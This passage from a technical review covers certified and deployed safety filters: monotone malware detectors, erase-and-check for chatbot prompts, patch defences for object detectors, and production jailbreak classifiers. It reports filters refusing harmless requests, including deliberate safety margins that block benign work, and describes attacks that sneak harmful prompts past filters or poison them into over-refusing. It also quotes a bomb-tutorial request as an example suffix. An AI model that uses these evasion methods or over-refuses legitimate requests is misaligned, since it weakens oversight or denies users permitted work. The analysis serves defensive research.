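| Linear classifier | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% |

Monotonicity lowered MalSets' F1 by 9.7 points, compared with 14.2 for boosted trees and 24.4 for DeepDrebin. MalSets still scored slightly higher than the unprotected versions of those two older detectors, but this reflects its better overall design. The best unprotected baseline, a 2026 detector called DRMD, scored 43.6.

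Neither max-pooling nor the text-embedding model explains most of MalSets' lead over other monotone detectors. Replacing the maximum with a sum of non-negative vectors lowered F1 only from 38.4 to 36.3. A version with a fixed list of 100,000 strings and no embedding model scored 40.5, higher than MalSets, although its confidence estimates were less reliable. The unconstrained network for individual strings and the training method probably matter more. MalSets' training gives malware extra weight to compensate for its rarity, but the boosted trees were trained without this weighting. The weighting affects where the alarm threshold ends up, and a lower threshold might have improved the monotone trees' F1. The comparison between the two versions of MalSets avoids this problem because both used the same weighting.

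### What an F1 score says about benign apps

Herzog and colleagues list false-alarm and miss rates among their metrics, but their tables give only F1. It is not possible to recover the benign pass rate from F1 alone. If a share $\pi$ of apps is malware, the detection rate is $R$ and the false-alarm rate is $a$, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi R}{\pi(1 + R) + (1 - \pi)a}.$$

About 9.5% of the apps in the test period were malware. At that rate, an F1 of 38.4 could mean anything from MalSets detecting 24% of malware with no false alarms to detecting all of it while flagging 34% of benign apps. For the unprotected version, the range is from detecting 32% of malware with no false alarms to detecting all of it while flagging 23% of benign apps. These figures are approximate because the published F1 is an average over months.

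If both versions had a false-alarm rate of 1%, the unprotected version would detect about 35% of malware and MalSets about 26%. This 9-point loss would be somewhat smaller than the 13-point loss in Incer and colleagues' test, but the 1% rate is only an assumption. Monotonicity might instead have hurt MalSets mainly by raising its false-alarm rate, as it did with Chen and colleagues' PDF detectors.

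### Retraining on attacks, and attacks that remove content

An unprotected detector can recover much of its performance under attack if analysts label some of the altered apps. In a further test, the attacker with full knowledge modified every malicious app, and the altered versions went into the monthly updates. Evasion of the unprotected MalSets design fell from 96.5% to 24.5%, and its F1 was 36.7, compared with 38.4 for the monotone version. When the attacker kept altering each app until the detector was confident that it was benign, so that analysts were unlikely to see it, the unprotected design's F1 fell to 30.3, while the monotone version's stayed at 38.4.

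The guarantee does not cover an attacker who removes or disguises malicious strings. The PDF attack that moved malicious code shows that removing malicious features without breaking the malware is sometimes possible, although Herzog and colleagues call it an open problem. Their claim that monotonicity makes MalSets robust to the removal of benign features does not follow, because removing any string can lower an entry of the app's vector if that string supplied the maximum. Monotonicity also does not protect against an attacker who corrupts the training data.

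The results come from one app store, and the detectors' ranking could differ on Windows programs, where text strings are only part of the available evidence. The results also don't measure how much accuracy a detector keeps by not protecting benign apps. Measuring that would require limiting the attack, because symmetric certificates, which protect both malicious and benign apps, are impossible against unlimited additions. The limit of 100 added pieces of code would be a natural choice.

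## Prompt filters and object detectors that raise an alarm if any variant looks harmful

A monotone detector needs special design and training, but an ordinary filter can get a similar one-sided guarantee without modification if the defender can undo the attacker's changes by trial and error. For each incoming input, the defender lists every input the attacker could have started from, runs the filter on each one, and raises an alarm if the filter flags any of them. This doesn't reduce detection, but it gives the filter many chances to raise a false alarm on a benign input.

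### The construction

Let $S$ be the set of inputs that the original filter, or base filter, flags. For an input $z$ that arrives, the possible originals are

$$A(z) = \{x : z \in B(x)\}.$$

This set includes $z$ itself, because the attacker may have changed nothing. The system flags $z$ if the base filter flags anything in $A(z)$.

Suppose the base filter flags a harmful input $x$, and an attacker turns $x$ into some $z$ in $B(x)$. Then $x$ is in $A(z)$, so the system checks $x$ and flags $z$. Every harmful input that the base filter catches therefore has a certificate, so the certified detection rate is at least the base filter's ordinary detection rate, however large the perturbation set is.

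The system flags the region

$$F = \bigcup_{x \in S} B(x).$$

As with an ideal filter, no smaller region gives the same guarantee. A defender could shrink the region only by dropping certificates for some inputs that the base filter flags. Dropping certificates for inputs it flags by mistake would be worthwhile, but a defender who could identify those errors would correct the base filter instead.

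The method is practical when $A(z)$ is small. If an attacker can append up to 20 tokens, the defender has to check only 21 possible originals, even though the attacker has an enormous number of suffixes to choose from. The possible originals are the received prompt and the versions without its last 1 to 20 tokens. Substitutions leave many more possibilities. If the attacker can replace one token of a 30-token prompt, and the vocabulary has 30,000 tokens, the defender has to check about 900,000 possible originals.

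### How false alarms grow

Suppose the base filter has a chance $q$ of flagging each of the $k$ variants of a benign input. The benign pass rate is then between $1 - kq$, if the filter never flags more than one variant of the same input, and $1 - q$, if it always flags either all of an input's variants or none. If the errors are independent, the rate is $(1-q)^k$. With $q = 0.1\%$, that is 98.0% for 20 variants and 81.9% for 200.

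The number of variants depends on where the attacker can add content:

| What the attacker can add | Checks for a 30-token prompt | Checks for a 1,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A suffix of up to 20 tokens | 21 | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 411 | 19,811 |
| Up to 6 single tokens, anywhere | 768,212 | about $10^{15}$ |

Suppose a filter must protect against an inserted block and still pass 99% of benign 30-token prompts. If the base filter's errors were independent, it could flag only about one in 41,000 variants of these prompts. Variants of the same prompt share most of their words, so real errors are correlated, and false alarms should grow more slowly with the number of variants than they would under independence. Raising the base filter's threshold also reduces false alarms, but every harmful prompt that the base filter then misses loses its certificate.

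### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues applied this construction to chatbot prompts in 2023 and called it erase-and-check. For suffix attacks, it removes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time and checks what remains each time. For an inserted block, it tries removing every block up to a maximum length, and for scattered tokens, it tries removing every small subset. It stops at the first alarm, so a harmful prompt may need only a few checks, while a benign prompt that passes needs all of them.

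Against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, replacing Llama 2 with a trained DistilBERT classifier as the base filter raises the certified detection rate from 92% to 100% and the benign pass rate from 97% to 98%. The DistilBERT figures come from 120 harmful and 120 benign test prompts. The certified rates are the same for all three kinds of attack, as the proof implies.

Only the benign pass rate and the running time depend on the attack. For the DistilBERT version, they were:

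| Attack | Most tokens erased | Safe prompts passed | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted block | 10 | 98.3% | 0.28 |
| Inserted block | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 |
| Scattered tokens | 2 | 100% | 0.32 |
| Scattered tokens | 4 | 100% | 4.59 |
| Scattered tokens | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 |

A pass rate of 98.3% on 120 prompts means two false alarms, which is consistent with an underlying false-alarm rate from about 0.2% to 6%.

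Training probably helped to keep false alarms this low. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on safe prompts with tokens erased, so that it learned to classify the fragments as safe too. They did not do the same with harmful prompts, because part of a harmful request may be harmless.

The short test prompts also helped keep the running time low. The safe prompts average 14 tokens, and a 14-token prompt contains only 105 blocks in total. Raising the maximum block length from 10 tokens to 30 adds only ten checks for such a prompt, which is why the running time hardly changed. These results may not carry over to a long document, which would need thousands of checks.

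Llama 2 had no training on fragments. It was instructed to answer "not harmful" if a request was unclear or incomplete, but its accuracy on safe prompts still fell as the erase length grew, and fell faster for inserted blocks than for suffixes. Kumar and colleagues stopped at blocks of 12 tokens because longer blocks reduced accuracy and increased running time too much.

The safe prompts were also easy. ChatGPT wrote them, and the published examples are on subjects such as solar energy and the life of Marie Curie. The pass rate for borderline prompts is unknown and probably lower, because erasing a single word, such as the "not" in "Explain how not to commit tax fraud", can make a harmless prompt harmful.

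Kumar and colleagues also tested three faster methods without certificates. Checking a random 30% of the erased versions caught over 90% of harmful prompts with adversarial suffixes, in less than 0.03 seconds per prompt. If the filter flagged only the original prompt without any of the suffix, a 30% sample would have caught about 30% of them, so the filter must also have flagged many versions with part of the suffix still attached. A second method, which repeatedly erases whichever token most increases the harmfulness score, caught over 94% of the attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of safe prompts. The third, which uses gradients to choose the tokens to erase, caught 76%. The attacks targeted only the base filter, so an attacker who knew about these methods might evade them more often.

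### A majority vote over the same variants

Kumar and colleagues compared erase-and-check with a majority vote over the same erased versions, a form of smoothing. The vote is close to a symmetric baseline because an attacker who adds a few tokens can change only a few votes in either direction.

A maximum erase length of 20 gives 21 votes, and the system flags the prompt if at least 11 are "harmful". Each added token replaces one vote, so the majority vote cannot certify anything against suffixes longer than 10 tokens, while erase-and-check certifies up to 20. Even at 10 tokens, a harmful prompt is certified only if the base filter flags the prompt itself and all ten versions that lack its last one to ten tokens. Harmful prompts in the test set average about 16 tokens, so few would still look harmful after losing ten. On a sample of 50 harmful prompts, the majority vote's highest possible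 certified detection rate was well below that of erase-and-check.

The comparison did not include benign prompts, so it lacks the majority vote's benign pass rate and is not a matched comparison. On benign prompts, the majority vote would do at least as well as erase-and-check if both had to protect against 10-token suffixes, for which erase-and-check needs only 11 variants. If at least 11 of the 21 votes are "harmful", at least one comes from a version with no more than ten tokens missing, which erase-and-check also checks. The majority vote therefore never raises a false alarm that erase-and-check would avoid.

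Certifying benign prompts against unrestricted suffixes would also be undesirable, because a symmetric filter would then have to let some harmful prompts through. If a filter certifies "Explain the theory of supply and demand" as benign against every 10-token suffix, it must still pass the prompt after someone appends "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb". The majority vote can make this mistake because a harmful request of ten tokens or fewer at the end of a long harmless prompt appears, whole or in part, in at most 10 of the 21 versions.

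### Certificates for small changes to embeddings

Erase-and-check certifies against edits to the text. Other methods certify against small changes to embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts tokens. The boxes that Kezins and colleagues drew around toxic examples are a one-sided test of a similar kind, applied to a filter's internal representations. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) certifies both classes.

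Thapliyal's certified classifier reads a comment one token at a time and updates a hidden state:

$$x_t = A x_{t-1} + B u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the embedding of token $t$. The score is a linear function of the final state and the last embedding. The attacker can change every number in every embedding by up to $\delta$. Let $a$ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of $A$, and $b$ the same for $B$. The uncertainty $w_t$ about the state then satisfies

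$$w_t \le a\,w_{t-1} + b\delta.$$

If $a < 1$, the uncertainty never exceeds $b\delta/(1-a)$. With $b\delta = 0.01$ and $a = 0.9$, that limit is 0.1. With $a = 1.1$, the bound grows without limit, reaching about 44 after 64 tokens. Thapliyal therefore adds a penalty during training whenever $a$ exceeds 1.

With $\delta = 0.0001$, the penalty raised the share of correctly classified comments with a certificate from 41% to 59%. For toxic comments alone, the share rose from 24% to 59%, though there were probably only about 34 of them, judging by the published percentages. The guarantee is also very weak, because a typical spelling mistake changes an embedding by more than 0.0001.

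Thapliyal describes the bounds as exact and the condition $a < 1$ as necessary, but neither is true in general. Interval bounds can be loose even for a linear classifier like this one, whose score is a weighted sum of the embedding values. The exact worst-case change in that score is $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Using that formula might have certified more comments, especially for the network trained without the penalty.

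The paper also presents a larger, nonlinear detector, without a certificate, for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safeguards. It caught all 100 harmful requests in a standard benchmark under six fixed attack templates, but at the default threshold it let through only 44.3% of borderline benign prompts, such as legitimate questions about security or chemistry. Raising the threshold cut false alarms to 1.0%, with detection at 99.0%. The 1.0% was probably measured on easy benign prompts as well, because there seem to have been 70 borderline ones, and one false alarm among 70 would be 1.4%.

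Changing the embeddings and editing the text can affect this detector very differently. A search for small changes to the embeddings lowered the average score of 20 harmful prompts only from 3.681 to 3.675. But an attacker who could replace tokens and see the resulting scores got 93% of 30 plainly worded harmful prompts past the detector within ten steps. An attacker with access to the model's gradients got all 30 past it.

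A simple logistic regression on each prompt's average embedding detected harmful prompts at least as well. This regression is easy to certify, although Thapliyal argues that it cannot provide certificates. If every embedding value changes by at most $\delta$, so does every value of the average, and the score changes by at most $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute weights. The same formula would give one-sided certificates if the defender applied it only to harmful prompts. Thapliyal did not train a one-sided version of either detector, so the results do not show how much protecting both classes reduces detection performance.

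### Patches that hide objects

An object detector draws labelled boxes around the things it finds in an image. An attacker can print a patch that makes the detector overlook something, such as a pedestrian in front of a car. For a safety filter, this is a miss, while a box around nothing or an alert when there is no patch is a false alarm.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) protects against one patch of unknown shape, size and position. The system draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it makes two masked images, each with one side blanked out, and it runs an ordinary detector on all 120. If a line does not touch the patch, one of its two masked images hides the patch completely, so the attacker cannot influence what the detector finds in that image. *ObjectSeeker* certifies an object if, for every allowed patch position, the detector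 still finds the object in at least one masked image that hides the patch completely.

Erase-and-check always includes the original prompt among the versions it examines, so its certified detection rate is as high as the base filter's ordinary detection rate. A masked image contains only part of the original, so an object that the detector finds in the full image may have no certificate.

The 120 masked images could produce many duplicate or spurious boxes. The system discards a box from a masked image if more than 60% of it lies inside a box from the full image, then merges the remaining boxes that overlap. It also requires higher confidence for boxes from masked images. These steps limit the loss of average precision (a standard score that combines precision and recall across thresholds) to about one percentage point. Increasing the number of lines lowered the score by less than half a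 point.

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021), an earlier system, adds a second network that looks for objects in small windows of the image. Each of the network's features depends on an area of only 33 by 33 pixels, so a small patch can corrupt only a few of them. The system raises an alert if the second network finds an object where the ordinary detector has drawn no box.

Robust image classifiers of this kind can lose more than 20 percentage points of clean accuracy, but DetectorGuard lost less than one point of average precision. All its boxes come from the ordinary detector, so when there is no attack, an object that the second network misses still gets its box. A false alert occurs when the second network detects something where the ordinary detector has drawn no box, either because nothing is there or because the ordinary detector missed a real object. In one test, the false-alert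 rate was 0.9% with a simulated perfect detector and 4.0% with a real one. Xiang and Mittal tuned the second network to favor missed objects over false detections, which reduced false alerts but also reduced the number of certificates. Incer and colleagues preserve clean performance in a similar way by combining a monotone malware detector with an ordinary one.

Xiang and colleagues tested both systems with the same ordinary detector on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, using a patch that covered 1% of the image. The last two columns show the share of all objects with a certificate.

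| System | Average precision | False alerts on clean images | Certified, patch far from the object | Certified, patch anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 94.3% | no alerts | none | none |
| DetectorGuard | 93.0% | 5.2% | 32.7% | 12.0% |
| ObjectSeeker, labels also certified | 92.9% | no alerts | 58.9% | 18.0% |
| ObjectSeeker, labels not certified | 93.2% | no alerts | 61.9% | 21.5% |

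Average precision can understate the effect of false alarms. DetectorGuard lost 1.3 points of average precision but raised an alert on one in twenty clean images, and it outputs no boxes when it raises an alert. The certificates are also lenient, because an object counts as found if a box covers any part of it.

The last two rows compare the same system with and without a guarantee on labels. Without it, an attacker may cause a motorbike to be labelled as a bicycle but still cannot hide it. Across two detectors and two datasets, dropping the label guarantee raised average precision by 0.3 to 0.5 points and certified detection by 2.5 to 4.4 points. Dropping it resembles using a cost matrix that assigns zero cost to confusing one harmful category with another, and the gain is similarly modest.

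Neither study has a symmetric baseline that also certifies against attacks that create false boxes. Xiang and Mittal suggest rechecking each box with a robust classifier but offer no certificate for this step. They also note that two defences against small changes to the whole image each lost more than 10 points of average precision on another dataset. Those defences cover a different kind of attack, so their losses do not measure how much precision one-sided protection saves.

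ObjectSeeker's larger certificates take much more computation than DetectorGuard's. ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times per image, while DetectorGuard roughly doubles the running time on a single graphics processor. With eight processors and other optimisations, ObjectSeeker can handle 25 images per second. Protecting against two patches requires applying every pair of masks, so the number of variants grows with the square of the number of masks.

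### Warnings when masked versions disagree

For image classifiers, a related method issues a warning if any masked version of an image gets a different label from the full image. The certificate covers every class and guarantees a warning whenever a patch causes a wrong label, but it allows false warnings.

The earlier system PatchGuard++ reduces false warnings by ignoring masked versions whose confidence is below a threshold, but it can certify an image only if every masked version gets the right label with confidence above that threshold. HiCert, introduced in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025), instead treats low confidence in a masked version as a further reason to warn. It can therefore certify images even if some masked versions get the wrong label, as long as those versions have low confidence.

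On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image, the gap between clean and certified accuracy was 0.1 percentage points for HiCert, compared with 9.1 for the best earlier method. But HiCert issues a warning on an unaltered image if the full image gets the right label and a masked version gets a wrong one. Every correctly classified image of this kind that HiCert adds to the certified set therefore causes a false warning.

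## Evidence from filters in use: false alarms and attacks that cause them

One-sided certification leaves benign inputs unprotected on the assumption that attackers gain when harmful content passes but nobody gains when a filter blocks benign content. If someone does gain from blocking benign content, a one-sided filter avoids losing accuracy by leaving the possible targets unprotected. Filters already in use also show how few false alarms operators tolerate, and therefore how high a benign pass rate a certified filter would need.

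### Who gains from a false alarm

Few dispute the first premise. *New data poison attacks on machine learning classifiers for mobile exfiltration* (2022) assumes that an attacker would naturally relabel malicious training samples as benign rather than the reverse. The second premise is sound when the sender of an input also controls its content, since people rarely want their own harmless messages blocked. But a rival, a saboteur or someone with a grudge can gain from having another person's input blocked.

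Senders of harmful content can also gain from false alarms. If they trigger enough of them, the operator may raise the alarm threshold or stop following up on alarms. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning on users' own devices, says that both protesters and distributors of the targeted material might overwhelm an image scanner with false alarms.

One-sided certification can make such attacks easier, because it brings the flagged region closer to benign inputs. In Huang and colleagues' malware tests, lowering the threshold enlarged the certificates for malicious files but cut the median radius for benign files from 137 edits to 10. With a monotone detector, anyone who can add enough suspicious content to a benign file can get it flagged, because nothing else in the file can offset the addition.

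### Chat filters that reject ordinary requests

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether an attacker could make chat filters reject harmless requests. They assumed the attacker could insert a short piece of text into the victim's prompts, for example by tampering with a template that the victim's software adds to every request. Their main targets were three generations of Llama Guard, a family of models that classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They also tested two GPT models, counting the models' own refusals as rejections. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each target rejected, averaged over 20 runs of the attack.

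| Target | Attacker's access | Text added at the end | Text added at a random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Full | 96.3% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Full | 97.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Full | 98.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Queries only | 85.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Queries only | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Queries only | 15.5% | 12.0% |

The added text averaged between 11 and 56 characters and did not need to contain a recognisable harmful request. Newer versions of Llama Guard were more vulnerable than older ones, which suggests that their developers had not tested for this kind of attack. Text designed for Llama Guard 3 made GPT-4o refuse only 0.7% of prompts. Zhang and colleagues credit GPT-4o's resistance to better reasoning, but GPT-4o differs from Llama Guard in many other ways, including size and purpose.

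Two existing defences weakened the attack, but they also reduced the filters' detection of harmful prompts to below 30% and raised the false alarm rate without any attack to above 10%. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) lists this kind of attack as a form of denial of service.

The experiment shows that attackers can exploit false alarms, but it does not show that benign prompts should have certificates against added text. Such certificates would force the filter to pass some harmful requests attached to harmless ones, as happens with the majority vote over erased versions. Controlling who can add text is a better defence against attacks that cause false alarms.

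### Innocent images that match illegal ones

Systems that search for known illegal images compare perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints designed to stay the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. If an innocent image has the same hash as a known illegal one, which is called a collision, the system treats the innocent image as a match.

Designers choose these functions so that accidental collisions are rare, but an attacker can create them deliberately. *Bugs in our Pockets* shows collisions for NeuralHash, a hash function that Apple developed and researchers extracted from its iPhone software, and notes that a toolkit for producing more was already public. It also cites Brad Dwyer's discovery of naturally occurring collisions in ImageNet. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) concludes that NeuralHash is not robust to manipulated images and warns that a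 leaked list of target hashes would make it even easier to mass-produce false matches.

These demonstrations show that false matches are possible, but they don't estimate how often an attack would succeed against a whole reporting system. Even if the rate were low, an innocent person whom the system reported to the police could be seriously harmed. Certifying illegal images against larger alterations would require the system to match a larger region around each image, which leaves more room for collisions.

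### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can contribute training data can change the filter itself. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) describe availability attacks, which use poisoned data to make a system unusable for its legitimate users.

In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), attackers who controlled 15% of the training data raised the error rate of two spam filters to as much as 30%. That figure combines misses and false alarms. About 39% of the emails were spam, so the filters could have misclassified anywhere from none to about half of the legitimate mail. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) develops attacks that degrade a model's performance on one chosen class and largely preserve it on the others, so an attacker could in principle target only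 the benign class.

Zhang and colleagues measured false refusals directly. After fine-tuning on 10 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of harmless requests and GPT-4o refused 2.3%. With 20 examples and a trigger phrase in the user's prompt, the rates were 77.8% and 12.5%.

Poisoning is not a reason to prefer symmetric certification, because a certificate describes how the trained filter responds to altered inputs. If poisoning has taught the filter to flag a benign input, the filter will flag it without any alteration.

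### Where the one-sided assumption still holds

Supporters of one-sided certification have three replies, which work better for some systems than for others. Attacks that cause false alarms often need access to the victim's input. Their effects are visible, so victims can appeal. A designer can still give benign inputs some protection, through a smaller certified radius or a non-zero cost in the cost matrix.

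The first reply is strong for a chat filter whose users type their own prompts. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker has tampered with either the victim's software or the model's training, and point out that a victim can remove inserted text by checking the configuration files. The reply is weaker for assistants that read other people's content. According to a help page from Anthropic, Claude's developer, the safety checks on Claude Opus 5 also cover files, web search results and material from connected services, so text the user did not type can set them off. Anyone who writes a web page that the assistant reads therefore has some access to its input.

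The operator decides whether users can see a false alarm. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, users could not see when one group of safeguards on language model development affected their requests. The developer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that attackers can probe visible safeguards, so these need to be more robust, while hidden ones could be narrower and cause very few false alarms. The company later called this the wrong tradeoff and made the safeguards visible. Telling users when a filter has affected their requests helps innocent users appeal, but it also helps attackers test the filter.

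A small benign radius could protect chat users from false alarms caused by spelling mistakes, but not from those an attacker causes by inserting a whole phrase.

The replies are more convincing for malware scanners. An attacker who can alter a company's software before it reaches customers can do more harm than a false alarm would. A blocked program is also easy to notice, and its maker can ask the antivirus vendor to correct the error, although customers may lose access in the meantime. Some protection for benign files is still practical if the perturbation set limits the number of edits. By the half-radius argument, certifying malicious files against 100 edits and benign files against 10 is as hard as one-sided certification against 110 edits. If the attacker can add unlimited content, no benign file can be certified.

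A reporting system for illegal images is the hardest case. The attacker can make a colliding image and send it to the victim without access to the victim's own pictures. The victim may not learn of the match until after a report. A human reviewer can reject a match that looks nothing like the illegal original, but this takes time and requires looking at private pictures. Certificates for the victim's own photographs do not cover an image the attacker made. The cost matrix for such a system should weight false alarms heavily, and one-sided certification is a poor fit unless someone checks each match before reporting it.

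All this evidence shows what attackers could do. It does not show how often anyone tries to cause false alarms in practice.

### Refusals and computing costs in deployed chat filters

False alarms do harm even without an attacker, and some operators of uncertified filters have published figures. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained to stop jailbreaks, using written rules about permitted and prohibited content. One classifier checks the user's prompt and another the model's answer. Anthropic reports that the filters reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

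Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried to reduce both false alarms and computing time. They first had the classifier judge each answer together with its prompt, because attackers had found ways to make an answer look harmless in isolation. They then put a classifier that needs little computing in front of a larger one. In the final version, the first classifier is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already produces while writing its answer. The probe sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to the larger classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block them. A false alarm from the probe alone therefore uses some computing time but does not necessarily block the user.

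The table compares four versions. The third column gives the number of serious vulnerabilities that human testers found per thousand attempts. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
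| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Answer judged with its prompt | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The original system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The new system uses 3.5% as much, so it adds about 0.8%, which agrees with Anthropic's separate estimate of about 1%.

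The improvement in refusals is less than sevenfold, although Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The 2025 figure is an increase in refusals on a sample of conversations, while the newer one is the share of individual queries that the filter flagged. In their own comparison, the rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one.

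The evidence for better robustness is also limited. Testers found only one serious vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but if the attempts were independent, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. Experts outside the main testing programme found universal jailbreaks, which work across most questions in a field, for the version with two classifiers in sequence.

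These tests certify nothing about attacks that the testers did not try.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a two-stage filter at OpenAI, in which a fast classifier identifies sensitive topics and a second classifier, which uses more compute, examines the exchanges flagged by the first. They don't report the filter's refusal rate or how much compute it uses.

### False alarms when the filter covers more topics

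The 0.05% figure comes from filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, subjects that most users never raise. Claude Fable 5 launched with much broader filters, which covered most requests about biology and chemistry and many about cybersecurity. When these filters flag a request in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model answers it. Developers using the API get a refusal unless they turn on this fallback, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic said at launch that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and that some of the affected requests were harmless. The 5% and 0.05% figures are not directly comparable, because a session can include many queries.

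Many of these false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its filters to flag some requests it knows are probably benign. With this "safety margin", an attacker who gets slightly past the filter's boundary is still likely to obtain only harmless material. The margin resembles the enlarged flagged region of a one-sided certified filter, but it has no defined perturbation set or proof.

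The same announcement gives an example of the tradeoff. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity filter, the company behind the filter trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reported that more detailed rules and retraining had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in the company's coding tool with the next version, Fable 5.1. But the company had also decided to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, so part of that reduction came from permitting more requests rather than from recognising benign ones more accurately.

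The launch of Fable 5.1 also provides a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. Vetted users can access the same underlying model with looser safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Much of that gap probably comes from tasks that the safeguards passed to a weaker model. Anthropic says it tried to address customer feedback with Fable 5.1, including feedback about safeguards, price and data retention.

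Better classifiers cannot prevent every false alarm, because a security researcher and a criminal may send the same request. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the company still handles this by checking who is asking. Fable keeps strong safeguards for the general public, while organisations doing legitimate biomedical or security work can apply for access to Mythos.

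### The benign pass rate a certified filter would need

If a filter flags 0.05% of queries and almost all traffic is benign, it passes about 99.95% of benign queries or more, since some flagged queries may be harmful. Kumar and colleagues' certified filter passed 98% of easy benign prompts when the perturbation set included suffixes of up to 20 tokens. On a service with a million benign queries a day, it would raise about 20,000 false alarms, compared with at most about 500 at the deployed filter's rate. This comparison disadvantages the certified filter, which has to recognise a much wider range of harmful requests. But the deployed filter handles longer and more varied prompts than the ones Kumar and colleagues tested.

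Their 120 benign test prompts are also too few to show that a filter meets this standard. Even if the filter raised no false alarms, it would take about 6,000 benign prompts to show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 0.05%. Those prompts should come from real traffic, and borderline cases should be tested separately. Arbiter, an uncertified filter, wrongly flags 4.8% of the borderline prompts in *XSTest*, a weakness that an average over mostly ordinary traffic could hide.

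The computation required can be another obstacle, depending on the attack. A linear probe needs little computation because it uses numbers that the chatbot has already computed. Chatbots process a prompt from left to right, so removing its last tokens does not change the numbers for the tokens before them. A probe that reads only the prompt could therefore run erase-and-check against suffixes with almost no extra computation. Erasing a block from the middle, however, changes the numbers for everything after it, so the chatbot would have to process the rest of the prompt again for each version. With blocks of up to 20 tokens, a 1,000-token prompt has nearly 20,000 versions. Running a separate small classifier on each version avoids this reprocessing but loses the probe's advantage of reusing the chatbot's numbers.

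A two-stage filter would also need a proof for both stages. If an attacker can lower the probe's score enough to stop it from passing a harmful exchange to the larger classifier, a certificate for the larger classifier does not protect against this attack.

### Gaps in the published figures

Production flag rates count false alarms and correct detections together. This matters little when the rate is 0.05%, because even if every flag were a false alarm, nearly all benign requests would still pass. It matters more for Fable 5, where a fallback may be an error, part of the deliberate safety margin, or a correct response to a dangerous request, and the published percentages do not give the share of each.

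The 0.05% figure also comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which the filter ran on real traffic without blocking anything. This is a good way to estimate false alarms in ordinary use. But users had no refusals to prompt them to reword their requests, and attackers could not learn from what was refused, so the rate could be different once the filter starts blocking requests.

None of the figures shows how many real attacks a filter missed, because a successful attack may leave no sign that anything went wrong. The figures also do not show what mix of attacks the filters face. Testers who earn rewards for finding jailbreaks look for misses, so their results do not measure attempts to block other users. An operator could learn more by investigating a sample of its false alarms and recording whether someone other than the user supplied the text that caused them. Without such data, a designer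 who assumes that attackers only try to cause misses is making a judgement about motives and access, and has to make it separately for each system.
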